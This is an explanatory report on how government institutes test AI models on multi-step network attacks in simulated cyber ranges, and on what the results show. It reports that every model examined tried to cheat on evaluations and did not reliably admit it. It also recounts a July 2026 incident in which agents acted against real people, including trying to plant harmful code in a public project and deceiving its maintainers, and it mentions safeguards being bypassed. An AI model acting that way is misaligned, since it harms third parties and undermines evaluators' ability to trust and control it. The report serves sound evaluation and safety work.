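# Testing AI Models on Multi-Step Network Attacks: More Reliable, or Newly Capable?

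## What is a multi-step network attack, and why are AI models tested on it?

A multi-step network attack is an intrusion into an organisation's computers that reaches its goal through a long series of actions on several machines, where each action makes the next one possible. Criminals and spies carry out such attacks, and so do the security professionals whom companies hire to find their weak points. Government institutes and private firms now test whether AI models can complete these attacks in simulated networks without human help. Scores on these tests rose steeply during 2026, but it is less clear whether the models became more reliable at things they could already do or gained abilities that earlier models lacked.

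### Networks and intrusions

A company network links an organisation's computers so that staff can share files, send mail and use common programs. It includes staff laptops as well as servers, which store data and run services for everyone else. Any machine on the network is called a host. Administrators usually split a large network into segments, or subnets, and restrict the traffic between them. They also give every account a set of access rights. For example, a receptionist can open the visitor log, the finance team can open the payroll, and a few administrator accounts can change almost anything.

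An intrusion normally starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns which machines exist and what runs on them. The attacker then gets in through a vulnerability, a weakness in a program or in how someone set it up. The first foothold tends to be modest, perhaps an ordinary account on an ordinary machine. So the attacker tries to gain greater access rights (privilege escalation) and to move from one machine to another (lateral movement) until they can reach their goal, which might be a copy of confidential data or control of the whole network. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of security tests for AI agents, lists much the same stages for its simulated networks. In practice the order is loose, because the attacker has to repeat the reconnaissance on every new machine.

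The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates advanced AI, found a small real example in its own research platform. In July 2026 it described a fault that could have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. Exploiting the fault took five steps in sequence. An AI model that AISI's engineers had set to search the platform for faults found it for under £150 in usage costs. The engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

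### The vocabulary of the tests

The models tested are general-purpose language models, the same kind that answers questions in a chat window. A model alone only produces text. To attack a network, it has to work as an agent, using software tools over many steps to pursue a goal by itself. The software that gives the model these tools, along with memory and instructions, is called the scaffold.

Scaffolds strongly affect the results. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model, and its success rate on their cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The consulting firm Booz Allen found a larger effect in September 2026. It had ranked 18 models by how far each got through an intrusion. When it gave the 15th-place model better attack software, that model matched the leader, according to The Next Web's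 *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a low score may only mean that nobody has built the right scaffold yet.

Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of text about the size of a short word. Evaluators set a token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and write in one complete attempt, called a run. The budget is a rough measure of effort and cost, and it varies widely between tests. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI gave models 2.5 million tokens for each short task and up to 100 million on a simulated network, and expected recent models to do even better with more.

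Safeguards limit harmful use of a released model through training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking accounts. Evaluators often switch them off. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so for the American closed models in a July 2026 comparison, because refusals would have hidden the models' full capabilities. CAISI (2026) noted that the public versions keep their safeguards on. The resulting scores therefore measure what the underlying model can do, not what a member of the public could get it to do. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, though, since by late 2025 AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

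### Why puzzles are not enough

Much of the early testing used capture-the-flag tasks. Each is a self-contained security puzzle that tests one skill and ends when the solver finds a hidden string of text, the "flag". Evaluators can run many of these tasks and mark them automatically. A cyber range is a simulated network, isolated from real ones, in which a person or an agent can attempt a whole attack. Experts build the network and arrange its weaknesses into a chain. In CAISI's description, the chain begins at initial access, so the exercise mostly leaves out breaking in from outside.

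Evaluators try to isolate these tests from real systems, but they have not always succeeded. The journalist Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. AISI disclosed that agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine cyber tests, and it has since changed the security of its test environment.

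A model can be very good at puzzles and still fail at a multi-step attack because the steps depend on one another. An agent that fails at the ninth step never reaches the tenth. Suppose an agent solves 95% of puzzles, completes each step of an attack at the same rate, and can't retry. It would finish about 19% (0.95³²) of its runs on The Last Ones, an AISI range with 32 steps.

Real agents can recover from mistakes, a skill that a short puzzle barely tests. The agent has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out where (possibly many steps before it got stuck), and go back to fix it. A puzzle is also guaranteed to have a solution, whereas much of what an intruder finds on a network leads nowhere, so the agent has to decide when to give up on a lead.

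Multi-step attacks are also hard because they are long. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person about 20 hours. Throughout the attack, the agent must keep track of what it has tried and remember details that seemed unimportant at first.

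The results support this, with some qualification. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could solve any of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. Yet on an early range with nine flags, models mostly captured only the easiest of the first three. AISI scored each of those flags separately, so that result reflects the difficulty of the individual stages more than the difficulty of chaining them. The April 2026 evaluation allows a cleaner comparison within a single model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level puzzles and finished The Last Ones in 3 out of 10 runs.

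### From chat questions to ranges

AISI adopted ranges largely because models kept outgrowing its earlier tests. Its cyber work began in 2023 with what it calls chat-based probing, in which testers asked a model questions and examined its answers. In its first year, the institute used hundreds of automated questions to assess a model quickly, had specialists probe it in depth, and ran trials to measure how much AI helped novices or students with a task. With these methods, AISI could assess how well a model advises a human attacker, but could learn little about what a model can do on its own.

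Capture-the-flag tasks came next. In May 2024 AISI reported on 95 public problems, 83 aimed at high-school students and 12 at university students. It later sorted its tasks by the experience a human would need. In late 2023 the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience. Two years later the figure was about 50%.

By February 2025, AISI was moving from adapting public puzzles to building its own cyber ranges, with varied operating systems and realistic network layouts. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the puzzles lacked realism and complexity and hardly represented the monitoring that defenders use.

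In May 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in the institute's narrow suite on every attempt, and the sixth too once testers removed the token cap. AISI expected each of these tasks to take an expert eight hours or more. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate the trend it wanted to track.

The first ranges remained unsolved only a little longer. By that same month, one model had completed both of AISI's published ranges, and the institute went on to build harder ones. The most recent result, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), concerns a network with stronger security controls and no planted route, meaning no chain of weaknesses deliberately added to make it solvable.

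Replacing tests in this way keeps them informative about the newest models, but it makes progress harder to interpret. No single test covers the whole period from the chat questions of 2023 to the ranges of late 2026. Often, few older models have taken the same test as a recent one, which makes it hard to tell whether the recent model can do something new.

### Who runs the tests

The argument for government testing goes back to AISI's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which held that a neutral third party should develop the evaluations because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, within the UK's science and technology department, in November 2023. It took its present name in February 2025. AISI tests some models before release, through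 voluntary arrangements with developers. It says that its tests are not safety certificates and that it cannot publish every result because some of the material is sensitive.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, works on defence. It publishes advice for organisations and tracks what attackers do. Its assessment team combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources to inform policy, as NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains. AISI consulted NCSC when building its harder ranges.

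CAISI is the British institute's American counterpart and part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The two bodies worked together when CAISI was called US AISI, and US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers a joint test from December 2024. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Private evaluators also run tests. Irregular, a security company that has also worked with AISI on token budgets, bases its scenarios on real incidents and builds new environments for them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that a model might otherwise succeed by remembering its training data. Developers test their own models too. They have the fullest access to a model and the largest stake in how the results look, a combination that worried the taskforce.

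### More often, or for the first time?

NCSC's statements from late 2026 show how easily two different claims can be confused. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in early November of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a vast scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September and that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). NCSC then published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December, the day of the Zero Energy result.

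Horne's warning and the statement of 24 November don't necessarily contradict each other. Horne was warning of a future rise in attacks that exploit old weaknesses. The statement described attacks already under way, which the agency linked largely to widely available attack software and cheap access to models. The strongest models in a laboratory may be well ahead of those the attackers were using. A step change is also any jump larger than the earlier trend predicted, whatever its cause. It could come from greater reliability (how often models succeed at a task they are able to do) or from a new capability (success at a kind of task that earlier models could not do with any reasonable number of attempts, budget or scaffold).

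A juggler who could keep three balls in the air for a minute in three tries out of ten, and after a month of practice can do it in nine, has become more reliable. If she can now keep five balls up, which she could never do before, she has gained a new capability. It is harder to tell which kind of improvement has occurred when a model finishes a 32-step range that every earlier model failed. The new model may have managed a step that none of them could do. Or earlier models may have been able to do every step some of the time, and the new model completed all 32 in one run. The completion rate, the share of runs that reach the final goal, rises in either case.

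## How is a cyber range test built, run and scored?

AISI has tested models from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, its 32-step range. The range simulates a small company's weakly defended network, with about 20 hosts in four subnets. The attack starts with reconnaissance and ends with control of the whole network.

### Building the range

AISI built its ranges with help from SpecterOps, a security firm that attacks its clients' networks to find weak points. According to SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, the scenarios reuse attack paths that worked on real clients. The individual weaknesses should therefore be realistic, but the collection as a whole is less so because it excludes networks where the firm's experts found no working attack path.

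AISI notes that The Last Ones, unlike Zero Energy, has a planted route. The agent still has to find this route, but evaluators know it exists, so they can rule out an impossible task when a model fails. They can also divide the attack into steps in advance and record how far each run gets. The drawback is that a real network may not contain such a route, because companies don't arrange their weaknesses so that each one leads to the next.

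AISI's estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours is rough, and an earlier public figure was about 14. For its short tasks, AISI timed experts on over a third and asked experts to estimate the rest. It warned that the estimates could be too high or too low, and it had only a few timings for the six longest tasks. For the ranges, it gives a single estimated figure. The 20-hour estimate is precise enough to distinguish an afternoon's work from a month's, but I wouldn't use it to compare two ranges of similar length.

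AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which is a computer system that runs physical equipment. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it has seven steps. That is less than a quarter as many as The Last Ones, yet the first model to finish The Last Ones could not finish Cooling Tower at the time. Step counts from different ranges are not comparable, because the builders of each range decide what counts as a step. AISI explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range, so its failure reveals little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

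### Running the test

The agent starts every run with access to the network, a setup that security testers call assumed compromise. AISI explicitly directs it to attack, and nobody helps it after that.

The evaluators count how many of the 32 steps the agent completes, but the agent doesn't learn this number. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which used AISI's data from The Last Ones, explains that the models found out only whether they had finished the whole task.

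The scaffold runs a simple loop in which the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it in the simulated network and returns the output, and the model reads the output and decides what to do next. A long attack produces more text than a model can take in at once, so once the record reaches a set length, the scaffold has the model summarise the older part and replaces that part with the summary. In the main experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, this happened at 130,000 tokens. The model can therefore lose details that its summary left out, which may explain some failures on long ranges.

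The budget of up to 100 million tokens per run is large because the model rereads the whole record at every turn, and every token it reads counts. If the record were always 130,000 tokens long, the budget would last about 770 turns. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a full run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

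A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget. Technical problems can also end a run early, and the evaluators then have to decide whether to count it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the older GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished. Calculating the success rate per attempt also requires knowing how many runs did not finish, and why.

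AISI usually gives a model ten runs, since the same model with the same instructions can take a different path each time. In the April 2026 comparison, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The older Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had only five such runs, although AISI had more data on them up to 10 million tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, also older, had no runs beyond 10 million tokens, so they can be compared fairly with the newest models only over the first tenth of the budget.

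### Reading the scores

AISI's charts for The Last Ones show the average number of steps completed as a model uses more tokens, with a shaded band from the worst run to the best. Horizontal lines mark milestones in the attack. Even when no model finishes, the average distinguishes a model that gets a third of the way from one that gets halfway.

The average number of steps can also hide large differences between runs. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its ten runs in April, and three of those runs completed all 32 steps. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps ((220 − 96) / 7). Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished, so Mythos Preview's failed runs got only slightly further on average.

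The average also gives every step the same weight, however hard it is, and doesn't show why a model stops. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI pointed out that such a curve doesn't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't sustain a long operation. Anyone trying to tell a new capability from better reliability has to find out which it was by reading the transcripts, the full records of what the agent did.

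The best run shows what is possible, which matters if an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. But it is a poor guide to typical performance, and it tends to improve as evaluators do more runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest reported solution of Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, the time given in the headline, and cost an estimated $50. Constantin also reported that the median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

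The completion rate is the easiest score to understand, but it doesn't reflect how far failed runs got. A model that always stops at step 31 scores the same as one that always stops at step 5. Once every run succeeds, the rate can't measure further improvement. It is also imprecise with only ten runs. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). A model that finishes one run in ten on average still has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten, so ten failures are weak evidence that a model can't complete the attack.

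Government testing bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran a joint exercise on testing agents, which examined how many attempts to run, among other questions of method. Britain led the cybersecurity part, which used short capture-the-flag tasks and two unnamed models. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were not much better than five.

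That advice doesn't carry over well to ranges. The exercise averaged over dozens of tasks, so good and bad luck partly cancelled out, whereas The Last Ones is a single task, so each run has a large effect on the result. A more relevant finding from the exercise is that, on one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 57% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 49%. With a single attempt per task, the testers would have recorded each of these as a plain success or failure. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider pass@k, which counts a task as solved if a model succeeds at least once in k attempts.

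### Choices that raise or lower the score

Like CAISI, AISI switches off safeguards, which raises the score. In AISI's tests, these are the developers' cyber classifiers, which filter out misuse. Anthropic says that running without such safeguards is standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

How well the score reflects what real users can do with a model depends on how the developer releases it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't filter their requests or ban them, so a test without those protections closely matches the access anyone can get. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 comes without the classifiers built into Anthropic's generally available model, but only invited users can get it, for defensive security work.

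Refusals that come from a model's training can remain even without filters. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, occasionally refused some of AISI's short tasks.

The lack of defenders also raises the score. Nobody monitors the network in The Last Ones or removes the intruder, and the network lacks much of the defensive software that companies often have. AISI also doesn't penalise the agent for actions that would set off an alert, so a clumsy, conspicuous agent can still do well if it eventually finds each next step. In April, AISI acknowledged that the lack of defences makes its ranges easier targets than many real networks. It expected that such ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it planned new ones with monitoring and live incident response.

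The simple scaffold has the opposite effect. AISI said in May that the scaffold and the cap on tokens both artificially lower success rates on the short tasks. In return, the simple scaffold makes models easier to compare. If engineers tuned the scaffold to each model, the scores would come closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, but a difference between two models might reflect only how well the engineers had tuned each scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods simple for a similar reason and regard their results as a lower bound.

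The instructions, settings and tools that testers choose can affect a model's results. In the joint exercise, one model solved 67.5% of the easier tasks with the standard instructions, but 62% when the testers asked it to set out its reasoning. The two models did best at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), so using one temperature for all models may favour some of them. When the testers removed one of the agents' tools, the agents found other ways to work and their success rate fell slightly, but one model used 120 times as many tokens on the easier tasks.

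The numbers are dated. AISI first posted about the exercise in July 2025, and the two models solved only about a tenth of the harder tasks. They stopped benefiting from extra tokens before using a million, whereas recent models keep improving far beyond that. The general lesson is less dated, and McFadyen and colleagues reach a similar one with newer models. They recommend that evaluators fully describe their set-up, report scores across a range of budgets and compare old and new models at the same budgets.

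The joint exercise also revealed problems in the tests themselves. An AI model scanned transcripts from the easier tasks for problems not directly caused by the agent's limited ability. In about half of the runs, the agent tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. Internet connection failures occurred in almost every hard task. Without the transcripts, the testers might have blamed the models for all these problems.

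### When agents break the rules

An agent can also cheat, which AISI defines as going outside the scope of the task, or doing something the rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. If a shortcut works and nobody notices, the score overstates the model's skill. If it fails, the agent has used part of its budget on something other than the task.

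On 21 July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for cheating had tried to cheat. CyberScoop lists five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The models were working on capture-the-flag tasks, not ranges, and nobody had prompted them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI thinks that how a developer trains a model has a large influence on whether it cheats.

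AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts for cheating attempts. AISI treats the resulting rates as minimums because the search may have missed cases. When asked, the models did not consistently admit to an attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence, because they often took a forbidden action without mentioning it there. Sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

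For its published capability results, AISI also has people read the transcripts. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. This is reassuring about past scores, but the reviewers could have missed shortcuts they didn't recognise. AISI also expects its methods against cheating to become less effective as models improve. CAISI has found cheating in its own tests too, and built a tool to search old transcripts for it. According to AISI, cheating also significantly affected the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models.

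Cheating is harder to define on a range without a planted route, because the evaluators want the agent to find ways through the network that the builders did not foresee. They can't disqualify every unexpected solution, so they have to decide in advance which systems and methods are within scope.

### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July, a few days after AISI published these findings, agents in one of its range tests took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The test compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs, and the actions occurred in 10 of those runs. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two, from a single run, to GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort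 by a single agent.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits an agent's access to outside systems. The agents did not break out of theirs. AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. By contrast, in the incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

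AISI gives several reasons for what happened. The task was hard, and the agents were persistent. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. The error can't be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI said in August that the evidence was mixed on whether the agents understood that their actions were real.

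The incident also matters for scoring, because a completion rate assumes that each run is a separate attempt. One agent left material in public that later agents found and used. If an early run can help later ones, ten successes may reflect only one independent discovery. AISI's report does not suggest that this happened to its published range results, but it does show that evaluators can't assume runs are independent when agents have open internet access.

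AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and began to check old results. iTnews reported that AISI had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. With support from NCSC, it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring of runs, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Under its August plans, staff would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, the monitoring would be able to block actions, and extra checks would confirm that agents could solve each task by the intended route.

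These changes may also affect the scores. With less internet access, an agent may have fewer tools, which would make a range harder, while correct instructions and fewer impossible tasks would make success more likely. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, before the changes, and GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, after them, so any difference between their scores may partly reflect the change in test conditions.

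## How far have models got on the UK institute's ranges?

AISI published range results in April, May, July and December 2026. In April, the best-performing model finished 3 out of 10 runs on a weakly defended network. In December, AISI reported that a model had finished 12 out of 12 runs on a hardened network, one set up to resist attack. The table lists the results in order of publication.

| Model | Published (2026) | Range | Runs | Average steps | Completions |
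| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | The Last Ones | 10 | 16 of 32 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | The Last Ones | 10 | 22 of 32 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Cooling Tower | not given | not given | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | The Last Ones | 10 | not given | 2 (later given as 3) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | The Last Ones | 10 | not given | 6 |
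| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Cooling Tower | 10 | not given | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | July | The Last Ones | 10 | about 11 of 32 | not given |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | July | The Last Ones | 10 | fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 December | Zero Energy | not given | not given | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 December | Zero Energy | 12 (one broke off) | not given | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 December | Zero Energy | 12 | not given | 12 |
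| Claude Mythos 5 | 8 December | Doing Life | 10 | not given | 2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8 December | Doing Life | 10 | not given | 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8 December | Doing Life Advanced | not given | not given | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8 December | Zero Energy | not given | not given | 0 |

Only rows for the same range are directly comparable, because the ranges differ in length, defences and goal. The results on The Last Ones all came before AISI changed its test conditions in the autumn, so that change doesn't distort comparisons among them.

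### The first completed attacks

In April, none of the eight models that AISI compared with Claude Mythos Preview finished a run on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview stood out more on this long attack than on short tasks. AISI described its results on ranges as "significant improvement" and its results on short puzzles as "continued improvement".

The success rate of 3 out of 10 depends partly on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the cap, so some of the seven failed runs may have needed more tokens. The others may have reached a step the model could not do.

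OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones in the same month. Since models from two companies finished it so close together, the cause was probably not specific to Anthropic's training. According to gentic.news, an AI news site, AISI warned that cyber capabilities were emerging from general gains in AI.

GPT-5.5's exact score is uncertain, because gentic.news reported 2 out of 10, while AISI reported 3 out of 10 in May and did not explain the difference. AISI may have repeated the test or marked a run differently. The difference matters little, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%, which largely overlaps with the range for three. Mythos Preview's score on expert-level puzzles also changed, from 73% in AISI's April report to 68.6% in the comparison with GPT-5.5, so comparisons between models are safer when both scores come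 from the same report.

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. A developer may produce several checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model under one name. The newer one finished The Last Ones in 6 out of 10 runs, twice as many as before. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, the range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 out of 10 runs.

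The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement than The Last Ones result, because the older checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of Cooling Tower and the newer one got through them. On The Last Ones, if the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time by chance. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model release. A score reported for "Mythos Preview" should therefore include a date or version.

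In April, AISI concluded from these results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How far behind were open-weight models in July?

The first models to finish The Last Ones were closed, so people can use them only through an interface the developer controls. In July, AISI published an estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, by using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available to everyone.

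AISI measures the gap by finding closed models that perform about as well as an open-weight model and counting the months between their release dates. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months comes from these two comparisons. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

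The headline also covers DeepSeek V4-Pro, but fits it less well. On short tasks, V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber tasks. V4-Pro therefore lagged the best closed models by more than seven months on the range.

Both open-weight models were further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges, but it considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept up at the start of The Last Ones, reaching step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model.

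The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if V4-Pro's failures were largely bad luck, but not if it always stopped at a step it couldn't do.

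AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the estimate does not predict how soon those models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI partly answered that question in December, when it tested models on a new set of ranges that included Zero Energy.

### The design of Zero Energy

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI intended it to remain difficult for some time. SpecterOps helped build both it and the earlier ranges, and NCSC reviewed the security design. The builders also used threat modelling, in which defenders work out how an attacker might proceed and protect the network accordingly.

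The range simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately administered parts, for ordinary corporate work, network management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections including a dedicated machine for administrators' sensitive work and security software that runs automatically to detect attacks on individual computers. The Last Ones range lacked much of this.

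The defences still had gaps. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked poorly in the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so by the November tests it may have contained weaknesses its makers had already fixed. No security team watched the network or responded to the attack. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, a smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to navigate.

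The most important difference from The Last Ones is that Zero Energy has no planted route. Its builders tried to leave no way through, so they could not be sure before the tests that anyone could solve it.

The agents had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, with no instructions on how to do it. They had no login details, internet access or human help. The goal was fairly narrow, since the agents could succeed without staying hidden, keeping their access or doing any damage.

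### Which models solved it?

AISI announced the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-6 Astra started 12 runs and succeeded in 11, and the other one broke off early because of a computing fault that had nothing to do with the model. If AISI had counted that run as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's completion rate would have been 92%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

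The two Astra models are too close to rank by completion rate. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 74% to 100% for twelve successes in twelve runs, and about 72% to 100% for eleven in eleven. The runs are good evidence that the models can solve Zero Energy reliably, but because they all attacked that one network, they are weaker evidence of how often the models would succeed on a different network with similar defences.

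The models did differ in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't measure skill alone, because time also depends on how fast the developer's computers run the model, and cost also depends on the price per token. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of its median time and cost.

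Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens on Zero Energy, which AISI considers significantly harder than The Last Ones. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each run on The Last Ones. With the same cap and the same way of counting tokens, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy would still have succeeded, so a larger budget can't be the main reason why this model did so well.

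The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret, because Thesis9 and Constantin report that it failed every attempt but don't give the number of attempts or the budget. Even if Sol had only three attempts, luck would be a poor explanation for the gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two models were equally good, the chance that all three failures among the fifteen runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455.

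The number of attempts matters much more for deciding whether Sol could not solve the range or was just unlikely to. Zero successes in 12 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and zero in 5 with up to about 52%. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The Astra models solved the range, so an impossible range does not explain Sol's failures.

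Part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models could also be due to the type of model rather than four months of progress, since Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line of models.

In a post that Constantin quotes, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", he wrote. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing. But AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so although the results show large progress between April and November, they don't give a rate that anyone could project forward.

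### How did the models work?

AISI was also struck by how the Astra models approached the problem. It said both had carried out "original and experimental security research". When they met a well-protected part of the network, they formed hypotheses about how it worked and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they learned from different systems, and built their own tools or repaired broken ones.

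AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before and, according to Zorz, took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. But the planted routes on the earlier ranges gave models less reason to work this way, so the behaviour is a new capability only if older models could not have done the same had they needed to.

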